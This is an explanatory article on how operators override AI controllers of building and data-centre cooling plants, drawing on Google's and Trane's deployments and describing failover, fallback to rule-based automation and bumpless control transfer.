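# Human override of AI control systems and fallback to rule-based automation

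## What does it mean to override an AI controller?

An AI controller is a learned system that chooses the settings or actions of a plant, vehicle or computer without a person approving each one. Companies now use AI controllers to run machinery that ordinary automation used to run, including the cooling plants of data centres and large buildings. The people responsible for the machinery can usually override the AI controller, which means transferring control from it to something else, most often the older automation. How much protection an override gives depends on what takes over and whether anyone notices in time that an override is needed.

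### The layers of a cooling plant

The cooling system of a large building is a good example because it has distinct layers of control, and the AI controller replaces only one of them. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two cooling plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane let a learned controller run both. In each plant, large refrigeration machines called chillers cool water, and pumps send it through coils in the building, where it picks up heat from the air before returning to the chillers. The chillers transfer that heat to a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside remove it by evaporation.

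The bottom layer is the machines, with their sensors and safety interlocks. An interlock is a simple local device that shuts a machine down before it damages itself or hurts someone, such as a switch that stops a chiller when water no longer flows through it. It works regardless of what the layers above command. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, argues that fast protection of this kind should stay independent of the learned model, and that the model should not be able to override it directly.

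The next layer consists of feedback loops, each of which holds one quantity at a target value, called the setpoint. If a chiller has a setpoint of 44°F (about 7°C), its loop measures the temperature of the water leaving the machine and raises or lowers the compressor's output until the temperature matches the setpoint. The loop cannot determine whether 44°F is a sensible setpoint.

The layer above makes that choice. In a conventional plant, this layer is a rule-based controller, which follows fixed rules written by engineers. The cooling industry calls it the Sequence of Operations. It runs inside the building management system, the computer that supervises the plant, and determines when each machine turns on or off and what setpoint each one gets. The rules come from experience and basic physics, and they are coarse. For example, colder water from the towers takes more fan power but saves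 power in the chillers, and the best balance shifts with the weather and the building's load. In the data that Luo and colleagues plotted, the rules kept the setpoint for this water constant.

The AI controller takes over this rule layer. Every five minutes it reads about 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps running. It discards the combinations that it predicts would break a limit and usually picks the remaining one with the best predicted energy use. The building management system runs its own safety checks on the command and can change it before it reaches the equipment. Feedback loops and interlocks keep working as before. Within the new layer, the engineers kept a hand-written rule for how many chillers to run, because that choice has effects for hours. The AI controller saved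 about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other compared with the conventional rules, and an operator would lose roughly these savings by switching back to the rules.

This layering makes an override fairly easy to build. The AI controller and the rules both produce setpoints and on/off commands, so the building management system only has to switch which output it uses. Factories and utilities have a similar stack. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue Model, which numbers the levels from field devices at 0, through local controllers and supervisory systems, up to business networks. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies, places predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, and large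 language models mostly in the business layers.

### Override, failover and fallback

An override is a person's decision to replace an action of the AI controller or to take control away from it altogether. The EU's AI Act provides for both. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and to interrupt the system with a stop button, or a similar means, that halts it in a safe state. The duty starts in December 2027 for one class of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

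A failover, like a human override, takes control away from the AI controller, but a machine triggers it. In the two buildings, this happened when the AI controller broke a limit by more than the permitted margin or failed to produce a command. A component called the switching monitor determines when control should pass. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists automatic failover and human override as separate safeguards in Google's data centres. The separation is useful because an operator may notice a fault that the monitor misses, and vice versa.

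The fallback is whatever controls the plant after an override. It can be a set of rules, a safe stop or a person. A stop button suits a machine that is harmless at rest, but a cooling plant must keep running after its AI controller is stopped, because servers and people still give off heat. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise argues that a robot that is balancing or holding something hot may do more harm by freezing than by finishing a controlled retreat.

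ISO/IEC's specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) divides a transfer of control into the old party releasing the controls and the new party taking them up. If an override completes only the release, nobody is in control of the plant.

### Who has to act

Arrangements for human supervision differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

In some systems, a person must approve each action before it is taken. Google's first AI system for data-centre cooling, in 2016, worked this way. It made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out. The operators told the developers that this took too much effort. Engineers often call the arrangement "human in the loop", though many writers also use the phrase for looser kinds of supervision.

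When a person supervises an AI controller and can intervene, the controller's action goes ahead unless someone stops it. AI-controlled cooling plants usually work this way because an operator could not review every decision and do any other work. One decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, each with a dozen settings. The drawback is that a lack of intervention counts as approval even when the operator has not looked at the screen.

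When no person is involved, interlocks, built-in limits and failover are the only protection. Some automated vehicles are meant to work this way, without relying on anyone on board or elsewhere to be ready to take control.

One plant can mix these arrangements. For example, an interlock may stop a pump without human approval, while the AI controller changes setpoints under supervision and needs a person's permission to start. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

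The arrangement on paper may also differ from the one in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whoever signs it. The document is mainly about decisions on people, such as welfare claims and exam grades, but supervision of a plant can weaken in a similar way through complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant.

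### Handing over to rules and taking over by hand

To override the AI controller, a cooling operator mostly just has to flip a switch. The rule-based automation that ran the plant before the AI controller was installed can run it again, though it uses more energy. The operator needs to know that something looks wrong but doesn't need to know the right setpoints.

A driver is in a much harder position. Carmakers and regulators grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and a Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but relies on a "fallback-ready user". CCAM Taxonomy's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), part of an EU-funded vocabulary for automated transport, defines this as someone qualified and able to drive, and receptive both to the car's requests to intervene and to evident failures. When the request comes, that person is the fallback and has to steer while working out where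 the car is, what the traffic is doing and what went wrong. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has the same task, which is called manual takeover.

A mistaken override is also more dangerous when driving than when cooling a building. If the cooling operator overrides the AI controller on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, the building uses somewhat more electricity until the controller is switched back on. A driver who takes the wheel unnecessarily may cause the accident they feared. A cooling operator can therefore reasonably override on much weaker evidence than a driver.

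Most research on people and automation comes from cockpits, cars and laboratory tasks modelled on them, and it only partly applies to cooling plants. Findings about how fast and how well people steer after a takeover have little relevance to an operator whose fallback is a set of rules. Findings about whether people notice a failing system are more relevant, since both drivers and operators have to notice a failure before they can act. They still apply only loosely, because a driver has seconds to respond and a personal stake in the outcome, while a plant operator often has minutes, a panel of alarms and several other jobs to do.

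A fallback to rules can also become a fallback to manual control. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC calls for failsafes that revert to "traditional automation or manual", and it warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A cooling operator can do without those skills as long as the rules work. If the rules are out of date, or a broken pump makes them fail along with the AI, the operator has to take manual control, as the pilot does.

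### What an override needs in order to protect anything

An override succeeds only if a person or a monitor notices the fault, the switch happens in time, the transfer is smooth, and the fallback works. It can therefore be no more reliable than the least reliable of these steps. For example, if operators notice half of the faults and no monitor catches the rest, half of the faults go unanswered even if every other step works perfectly.

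Whether an operator notices the need to override an AI controller depends partly on the system's design. ISO/IEC call an AI system controllable only if it shows its state to whoever is in charge and accepts and carries out their instructions. An operator who sees only that the controller is "on" has little information for judging whether to step in. Relying on the system to signal that it needs help is also risky. The EDPS points out that automated systems are often poor at assessing their own limits, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue operating if it was not given a way to hand over control.

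An override prevents harm only if the total time needed to notice the fault, decide, switch to the fallback and bring the plant back within limits is shorter than the time the fault takes to do harm. A building full of cool air and cold water allows some delay, but a robot arm about to strike someone allows almost none. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns such hazards to automatic local protection because people react too slowly. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right, and this hesitation also uses up time. Similarly, the survey notes that an emergency button protects little if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it.

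The transfer needs to be smooth because the plant is running while control is transferred. Suppose the AI controller has let the chilled water rise to 50°F and the rule-based setpoint is 42°F. If the setpoint drops to 42°F all at once, every running chiller goes to full power and more may start. Engineers therefore want a bumpless transfer, a change of controller that causes no sudden change in the commands sent to the equipment. People also need to know who has control, because otherwise each party may wait for the other to act.

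The last condition, a fallback that works, has to be proven separately. CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback* treats driving and fallback as distinct functions and notes that being able to do one does not imply being able to do the other. In a cooling plant, the rules have the advantage of a long record, but they depend on much of the same equipment as the AI controller, including its sensors. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose thermometer read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The AI controller learned to allow for the difference. A rule that set the chiller to 45°F would have produced water at 43°F, which wastes energy but does no harm. If the thermometer had read too low instead, the rules would have sent out water that was too warm while the chiller's reading was on target.

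## How was override built into Google's cooling controllers?

Between 2014 and 2018, Google went from using software to advise on data-centre cooling to letting software control it. Joe Kava, Google's vice-president for data centres, traced the work to a side project of Jim Gao, an engineer on his team, in *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014). Gao used readings from existing sensors to model how efficiently a data centre runs, and his tool suggested small changes, such as to water temperatures in the chiller system. Kava said that such tools would not take over the management of any data centre, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*.

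By 2016 Gao and engineers at DeepMind had a system that recommended settings to operators. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe three groups of neural networks trained on the plant's records. One group predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the whole building's energy use divided by that of its computers. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check whether a recommended setting would break an operating limit. On a test day at a live data centre, PUE dropped sharply when the engineers turned the recommendations on and jumped back up when they turned them off. Evans and Gao report a 40% saving in cooling energy.

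The operators learned from this advice that, for example, spreading the cooling load over more machines saves energy. According to Gamble and Gao, carrying it out took so much effort that they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 an AI controller was setting the cooling directly in several data centres, and operators had gone from approving each change to stopping the ones they disagreed with.

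### The five-minute cycle and its safeguards

The AI controller runs in Google's cloud every five minutes, the same interval as the later controller in the two Trane buildings. Each time, it takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It sends the data centre the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that meets a set of safety limits, and the local control system applies those settings.

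Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards around this cycle. Two of them filter commands before they reach any equipment:

- **Uncertainty estimation.** The controller calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- **Two-layer verification.** The controller checks its chosen action against limits that the operators defined, and the local control system checks it again against limits of its own. A software fault in the cloud therefore can't push the plant outside the local limits.

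These filters can't catch every bad command. One that wastes energy or wears out a pump can still be within every limit, and one that looks safe can still lead to water that is too warm. Two more safeguards operate while the plant runs:

- **Continuous monitoring.** The system checks whether the AI controller is violating the safety constraints.
- **Constant communication.** The cloud and the plant stay in contact. Without this, a broken connection could leave the plant running on old settings as the weather changed.

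The other four apply when the AI controller loses control:

- **Automatic failover.** If the AI controller violates the safety constraints, the system switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state.
- **Smooth transfer.** The failover avoids sudden changes to the plant.
- **Rules as backup.** The conventional on-site rules remain available.
- **Human override.** An operator can intervene at any time, and the operator's decision supersedes the AI controller's.

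### Failover and operator exit

Google's operators can leave AI mode at any time, which passes control to the on-site rules. A failover happens only when a limit is broken, and it leads to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao do not define this state, which might mean holding the last settings, switching to a fixed set of cautious ones, or running the on-site rules.

In an emergency, holding the last settings avoids a sudden change, but if those settings caused the violation, it continues until something else changes them. Cautious fixed settings would correct the problem but require a larger change. Gamble and Gao also don't explain how the smooth transfer works, or whether a person has to approve the AI controller's return after a failover.

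Kava told MIT Technology Review, in *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, that a data-centre manager can watch the system work, see how confident the algorithm is in each proposed change, and intervene. The confidence figure is probably less useful than it seems for deciding whether to leave AI mode, because the controller has already discarded the actions it had low confidence in. Most of the actions a manager sees will therefore have a high figure, and a mistaken action can have one too.

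The operator's sense of what looks normal is also an unreliable guide. During a tornado watch at a Google data centre in the American Midwest, the AI controller changed the cooling plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive. After a closer look, they concluded that the change was right for saving energy in those conditions, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). In written answers for Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao gave another example, in which the AI suggested reducing the flow of water that carries heat away when conventional practice was to increase it.

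An operator who overrode every surprising setting would therefore lose much of the benefit of the AI controller. But these stories come from a company describing a success, and nobody has published a list of surprising settings that turned out to be wrong. Without such a list, it's impossible to tell how often an operator's doubt is justified.

Kava also said that managers trusted the earlier recommendation system and had few concerns about giving the AI more control. This is an executive's impression rather than a measurement. Gamble and Gao write that operators are "always in control," meaning that operators can always leave AI mode, but they do not report how often operators did so, how often the system failed over, or what prompted either.

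### The rise in efficiency and the narrow operating range

Gamble and Gao report that the AI controller improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. They measured efficiency as the electrical power needed per ton of cooling (about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed). Over the same period, the controller's training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

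The comparison was with the plants' performance before AI control, so it can't fully separate the AI controller's effect from other changes, such as different weather or better-maintained equipment. The 30% also isn't directly comparable to the 40% from 2016, which was a reduction in total cooling energy.

The engineers accepted smaller savings by confining the AI controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This is a sensible precaution, because operators have more time to notice a fault when a plant stays near familiar conditions. However, a good safety record in the narrow range is weaker evidence that the controller would be safe in a wider one.

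### The switch in the Trane buildings

In both plants that Luo and colleagues describe, a modified building management system could follow either its own rules or commands from their AI controller, BCOOLER.

Rule-based control was the default. BCOOLER could send commands, but they had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Besides the automatic failover, the developers and Trane could each disable BCOOLER by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, without having to show that anything had gone wrong. After a manual shutdown, only Trane could turn BCOOLER back on, again by flipping the switch.

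Taking control away from BCOOLER was therefore easier than giving it back. This suits a plant where a mistaken override only wastes some energy. The design has no neutral state, since the rule-based controls take over after either an automatic or a manual exit.

### How BCOOLER chose a command

BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. An action constraint limits the command itself, such as the lowest setpoint a chiller may receive. The software can guarantee that these constraints are met because it generates the commands. An observation constraint limits what happens afterwards, such as the highest temperature the chilled water may reach. BCOOLER could only predict whether an action would satisfy these.

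At each five-minute step it worked as follows:

1. It generated candidate actions that satisfied the action constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on the 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design but different random starting points, so the spread of their answers gave a rough measure of uncertainty.
3. It discarded every candidate that failed the test μ + ασ ≤ u for any observation constraint. Here μ is the average prediction, σ is the standard deviation across the networks, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the test is. Luo and colleagues set α to 1.
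4. It scored the remaining candidates on predicted energy use and normally chose the one with the lowest μ + ασ for energy.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks' predictions average 44.2°F. If their standard deviation is 0.5°F, the average plus the standard deviation is 44.7°F and the candidate passes. If the standard deviation is 1°F, the sum is 45.2°F and BCOOLER rejects the candidate.

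About 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day, BCOOLER explored instead of choosing the candidate that appeared best. It favoured candidates with promising but uncertain energy use, so that it could learn from the result, but still applied the cautious test to the observation constraints. A strange setting might therefore have been a deliberate experiment, which is another reason why an odd command is weak evidence of a fault.

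If no candidate passed the tests, BCOOLER returned control to the rule-based controller. This sometimes happened because the constraints contradicted each other. The facility managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never had to write out every limit mathematically. Luo and colleagues also found cases where the rule-based controller took an action that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, and they worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

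Some exits therefore resulted from badly written limits and others from bad data. The team traced some sensor and data problems only after close monitoring or after noticing that the building had "kicked out" BCOOLER. A count of exits would be a poor measure of how well the AI controller performed, so a log of their causes would be much more useful, but Luo and colleagues publish neither the count nor the log.

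### Comparing the AI controller with the rules

The Trane experiments gave more convincing evidence of savings than the 2018 figures did, because they compared the AI controller with rules running in the same season. BCOOLER and the rules controlled each plant on alternate days for about three months. Luo and colleagues calculated the 9% and 13% savings by comparing hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The rules were a fairly strong baseline, since engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for AI control.

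BCOOLER saved less energy in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run close to full capacity and there is less to optimise. Overriding it therefore increased energy use least when the plant had the least spare capacity.

In the experiments, BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the rule-based fallback. Sometimes the limits were too tight for either to meet. An operator who switches to the rules because a temperature is too high therefore can't assume that they will bring it back within the limit. Automatic failover also achieves little if the rules would have broken the same constraint in the same conditions.

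Alternating every day also meant dozens of planned handovers at each site, which is good evidence that the switch worked in routine use. But Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover from their analysis so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. Although this made the energy comparison fairer, it left out the period that matters most for judging an override, when the new controller starts with the water temperatures and running machines left by the old one. The handovers were also scheduled, whereas a real override often happens when the plant is already running badly.

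The team retrained BCOOLER every day during the experiments, eventually using only data from periods when it had been in control. Operators who came to trust it after a good month were therefore supervising a slightly different controller from the one that had performed well.

### Was the 2018 system reinforcement learning?

MIT Technology Review described Google's 2018 system as reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves its choices using feedback on their results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts the Trane experiments as reinforcement learning, but does not count Google's data centres without a public primary source showing that they didn't use predictive control. In predictive control, a model forecasts the results of possible actions and the controller picks the best one.

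Gamble and Gao's description fits either method. The best evidence for reinforcement learning comes from Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind and Google, who describe BCOOLER's core reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The two methods differ little here, because BCOOLER also forecasts the results of candidate actions and picks among them. This shared feature matters more for an override than the label does, because a controller that compares explicit candidates can reject the unsafe ones before it sends a command.

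### Later deployments

Learned cooling controllers have since spread beyond Google, but most research on them still does not include tests in a real plant. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, examined 28 studies of data-centre control methods. Researchers had tested 18 of the methods only in simulation and just five on physical hardware or in a working facility. These counts are approximate because they come from a single round of coding from abstracts. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) also describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as in its early stages.

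Since 2021, Meta has used a learned controller to set how much air its fans supply in one data-centre region. Engineers trained it in a physics-based simulator, partly so that it could learn about conditions missing from the historical records. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water, and a rollout to other existing data centres. The AI's airflow setpoint replaces one that the building management system used to calculate from a few measurements. The old calculation would be a natural fallback, but Meta describes neither a fallback nor an override.

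Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested an AI controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The controller directly set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units, a job that feedback loops in each unit normally do. It therefore replaced a lower layer of control than Google's system did, and operators had a different fallback, which was those feedback loops.

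The data centre's operator at first let the researchers control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room. After seeing the results, the operator allowed 6 and then all 11. While the AI ran four units, the other seven stayed under conventional control and could have made up for at least some of its mistakes, even unnoticed ones. A staged introduction therefore limits the damage from a missed fault, which an override switch cannot do. But this protection shrinks with each stage and is gone once the AI runs every unit.

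Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21% and no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. The largest savings are less certain, because they come from comparing autumn runs with conventional control on two days in May. The safety record is encouraging but short. If violations occurred at random and at a steady rate, 2,000 hours without one would be consistent with a true rate of about one a month.

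Some newer designs also move the AI controller into the building. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed system that controls heating and cooling valves every five minutes and learns on a device at the site. It has a built-in safety envelope, and a separate component judges whether each AI action helped by estimating what would have happened without it. Because the system runs on site, it does not need the cloud connection whose loss Google's design had to guard against. The comparison could also give an operator better grounds for an override than a confidence figure, if the estimate is accurate.

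These savings may not be a reliable guide to how much an operator would lose by overriding the AI. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures are not always comparable and may be little help in predicting what another site could save. Google's 40% saving from 2016 remains the industry's best-known benchmark, although it came from a system that only made recommendations.

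## How can control change hands without a jolt?

While an AI controller runs a plant, the fallback often keeps calculating commands that have no effect. An override connects the equipment to those commands, and if they differ from the AI controller's, valves and motors move suddenly. Plants had this problem long before AI controllers, because operators have always switched feedback loops between manual and automatic. The standard solution, bumpless transfer, also works for an AI controller that moves valves directly, as in the Chinese server rooms where AI replaced the cooling units' feedback loops. An AI controller that chooses setpoints or starts machines needs further measures.

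### Why an idle feedback loop goes out of date

Most feedback loops use proportional-integral (PI) control or PID control, which adds a third term. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of over 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, which found that 97% of the feedback loops used PID. A PI controller calculates its command as

u = K·e + I

Here u is the command, such as how far to open a chilled-water valve, and e is the error, which for cooling is the measured temperature minus the setpoint. A positive error, meaning the room is too warm, therefore opens the valve. The gain, K, sets how strongly the valve responds to the present error. The integral term, I, is a running total of past errors, which rises while the room is too warm and falls while it is too cold.

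The loop needs I because K·e is zero when the room is at its setpoint, yet the valve usually has to stay partly open to keep it there. I settles at the opening that the present weather and load require. Once something other than the loop controls the valve, I no longer tracks that opening.

Suppose an AI controller is holding the valve 62% open. The fallback loop has a gain of 4 percentage points per degree, and the room is 1.5 degrees above the loop's setpoint. The loop last ran in cooler weather, when an opening of 35% was enough, and its integral term, I, has stayed at 35. If an operator switches to the loop, it calculates 4 × 1.5 + 35 = 41%, and the valve closes by 21 points even though the room is too warm.

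The loop will correct this, but slowly. Each minute, I changes by K·e/T, where T is a setting called the integral time. If T is 10 minutes, an error of 1.5 degrees adds 0.6 points a minute, so making up the missing 21 points would take 35 minutes. The real recovery would be somewhat faster, because the room would warm up and increase the error.

Letting the idle loop keep adding up errors doesn't help either. At 0.6 points a minute, the integral term, I, would climb from 35 to 100 in less than two hours, because the loop cannot move the valve to remove the error. This buildup, called windup, also happens when a machine reaches its physical limit. Åström and Murray simulate a car whose cruise control winds up on a hill too steep for the engine. The throttle stays fully open after the car regains its set speed, so the car overshoots.

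### Calculating the integral backwards

To remove the jump, the software calculates the value of I that reproduces the live command. In the example, this is 62 − 4 × 1.5 = 56. The loop then starts at 6 + 56 = 62%, so the valve doesn't move during the switch. The process-control consultant Greg McMillan gives the same formula in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*

Many industrial controllers do this calculation automatically. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes one that also handles loops without an integral term, by adjusting a fixed bias instead. An engineer can turn this adjustment off with a single setting, but those loops then no longer transfer smoothly.

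Back-calculation prevents a jump at the switch, but the valve still moves afterwards. The room is still 1.5 degrees too warm, so the integral term I grows from 56 and the valve gradually opens. Some plants also prevent this movement by changing the loop's setpoint to the present temperature. The error is then zero, I is 62, and the valve stays where it is until the temperature or the setpoint changes.

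This setpoint tracking is convenient for a planned switch but can defeat the purpose of an override. If an operator overrides the AI because a room is too warm, the fallback would adopt that temperature as its target. McMillan argues that every loop should transfer smoothly whatever its setpoint, and that setpoint tracking should be optional, depending on what the process and its operators need.

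### Tracking the live command

Because an override can come at any moment, a controller can also keep I up to date the whole time it is idle. Åström and Murray describe a loop that does this by feeding back the difference between the live command and its own output. With v as the live command and u as the idle loop's output, the integral term changes at the rate

dI/dt = K·e/T + (v − u)/τ

The first part accumulates errors as usual. The second pulls the idle loop's output towards the live command at a rate set by the tracking time, τ. If τ is one minute, about 63% of the gap closes in the first minute and nearly all of it within five.

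The match isn't quite exact, because the accumulating error keeps pushing I away from the right value. With a constant error, the idle loop settles at K·e·τ/T above the live command. In the example, with τ at one minute and T at ten, this is 0.6 points, which is too small to matter. But according to the documentation for the simulation program 20-sim, too short a tracking time makes a controller perform worse, and some authors therefore set τ equal to T. The idle loop would then settle 6 points too high, and the valve would jump from 62% to 68%. A short tracking time avoids this, though Åström and Murray warn that if it is too short, measurement noise can disturb the integral. Another solution is to stop accumulating the error while the loop is idle.

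MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer Between Manual and PID Control* simulates the same switch with and without tracking. With tracking, the measured output follows the target of 40 without a bump. Without tracking, the output swings so far that the plot's axis extends to 600, compared with 50 for the other run. Real equipment would reach its limits first, but the simulation shows how much the integral can accumulate before a switch if there is no tracking.

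The method applies directly to AI controllers that move equipment themselves. Ai-OPs' *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), documentation from a company that sells such controllers, tells engineers to make the fallback loop track the AI's output whenever the AI is in control.

A loop can also avoid a stale integral altogether by calculating only changes to the command and adding them to a total that all the controllers share. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) tested this by switching between a PI controller and a more elaborate one, and the command stayed smooth even when the switch happened while the system was still settling. More complex controllers may store many values besides an integral, which makes them harder to prepare. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) notes that bumpless methods usually need a precise model of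 the whole plant, and instead uses recorded signals to initialise its incoming controller.

Tracking can fail without anyone noticing, because an idle loop's output doesn't move anything. If the tracking signal froze when the valve was at 35%, the loop would resume at 35% even if the valve had since moved. The loop can also track the wrong signal. If the AI controller requests 80% and the building management system cuts this to 62%, a loop that tracks the request would start at 80% and open the valve by 18 points. The loop should track the command that the equipment received. An alarm that compares the idle loop's output with that command would reveal both faults before an operator needs the override.

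### When the AI controller chooses setpoints

In Google's data centres and the Trane buildings, the AI controller mostly sent setpoints to feedback loops that kept running after a switch. Their integral terms stayed current, so they didn't need back-calculation at the switch. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as one of the main ways to add learned control to a building. The jolt in such a plant comes from a sudden change of setpoint.

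If the setpoint of the loop in the earlier example drops by 1.5 degrees, K·e immediately rises by 6 points and the valve opens 6 points further. Engineers can soften this jump by letting the proportional term respond only to the measured temperature, so that a new setpoint affects the valve only through the integral. In Åström and Murray's cruise-control simulation, this change removes the overshoot after a driver selects a higher speed. But the plant's engineers have to make the change in every loop, and some loops are inside machines they can't reprogram.

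A setpoint ramp works from outside the control loops by changing their target gradually. Suppose the AI controller has set the chilled water to 5.5°C and the rule-based setpoint is 7.0°C. Both values are realistic, since one of the simulated plants in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) allows setpoints from 5.5°C to 11°C. If the setpoint changes in one step, every chiller is left producing water 1.5 degrees colder than its target. The chillers cut their output, and some may shut down and have to start again when the water warms up.

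With a ramp, the setpoint instead rises by 0.25°C every five minutes, from 5.5°C to 7.0°C over 30 minutes. The chillers reduce their output in six small steps, so the operator has time to see how the plant responds.

The rate limiter has to sit between the switch and the loops. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) places one there in a simulation where a language model chooses targets for a distillation column. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), a language model can change the setpoints of a simulated chemical plant but not its valves, and the system rejects changes that are too large or come too soon after the last one. These checks apply to the model's proposals, so if a plant has no other kind of limit, an override bypasses them and the first rule-based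 setpoint arrives as a full step.

### When machines start or stop

A ramp can't smooth the switching of a chiller, because the machine is either on or off. If the AI controller has been running three chillers and the rules specify two, one has to stop and the other two have to take up its load.

Chillers also have minimum run and rest times, since frequent starts wear out their motors and compressors. Suppose a chiller has to run for at least 30 minutes and the AI controller started it 10 minutes before the override. The rule-based controller must then wait another 20 minutes before stopping it, so it needs the actual start time. If its timer starts at the override, it will wait too long, and if it has no timer, it may stop the chiller too early.

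The rules should start with the chillers already running and turn them on or off one at a time. The setpoint ramp also has to allow for minimum run times. If the setpoint rises while an extra chiller has to stay on, all three may have too little load. In the Trane buildings, engineers avoided part of this problem by keeping a hand-written rule for the number of chillers. If the same rule applies before and after an override, the override alone doesn't start or stop a chiller.

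### When the AI controller is unreachable

A handover is harder when the AI controller can't take part in it. Google's safeguards included constant communication between the cloud and the plant, and Ai-OPs allows AI control only while the connection is valid and the model is in a good state. When the connection breaks, the local system has to manage the transfer without the AI controller, so it needs a local record of the last executed commands and each machine's start time, and it has to run the ramp itself.

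The smoothest response to a broken connection is to keep the last settings. Rosenthal's simulation gives some idea of how well this works. A separate program simulated the effects of each target the language model proposed, and if it predicted a violation, the column kept the last target that had passed. At one operating point where the model tended to drift from the required purity, this reduced the worst accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for the conventional controller. Holding the last target limited the error but didn't bring the column back to its specification. In a cooling plant, the last settings also become less suitable as the weather and load change.

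### When the rules take over in unfamiliar conditions

AI controllers save energy partly by running a plant in ways the rules never would, so the fallback may have to start from conditions nobody tuned it for. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list system gain that varies with load as a threat to stability. When gain varies this way, the same valve movement may change the temperature much more at low load than at high load.

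Åström and Murray show why this matters with an example of proportional control on a simple simulated process. With a gain of 5, the process oscillates but settles, and with a gain of 8 it becomes unstable. If the process responded 60% more strongly, a gain of 5 would have the same effect as a gain of 8 on the original process. Rosenthal similarly reports that fixed PID settings tuned at one operating point did not carry over when the column's feed was 20% higher or lower.

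A bumpless transfer does not prevent this, because it only keeps the command continuous at the switch, and the oscillation builds up afterwards. One precaution is to keep the AI controller within the range that the fallback can handle. The narrow operating range that Google's engineers chose has this added benefit. Another precaution is to test the fallback from conditions that the AI controller creates, such as unusually warm water on a hot afternoon. Testing it only after a day of rule-based control will miss the difficult cases.

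### Smoothness against speed

Every technique for a smooth transfer preserves some of what the AI controller was doing, which helps if the AI was working well and does harm if it wasn't.

Suppose a fault has made the AI controller close the valve to 10% while the room is 1.5 degrees too warm. Back-calculation sets I to 10 − 6 = 4, so the fallback also starts at 10%. The transfer would be bumpless, but it would preserve the faulty valve position. At 0.6 points a minute, the loop would need almost an hour and a half to return to 62%. It would recover faster than that only because the room would get hotter and increase the error.

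A ramp has the same weakness. If water at 7.0°C is too warm for a server room and the rules specify 5.5°C, a 30-minute ramp leaves the water too warm for most of that time.

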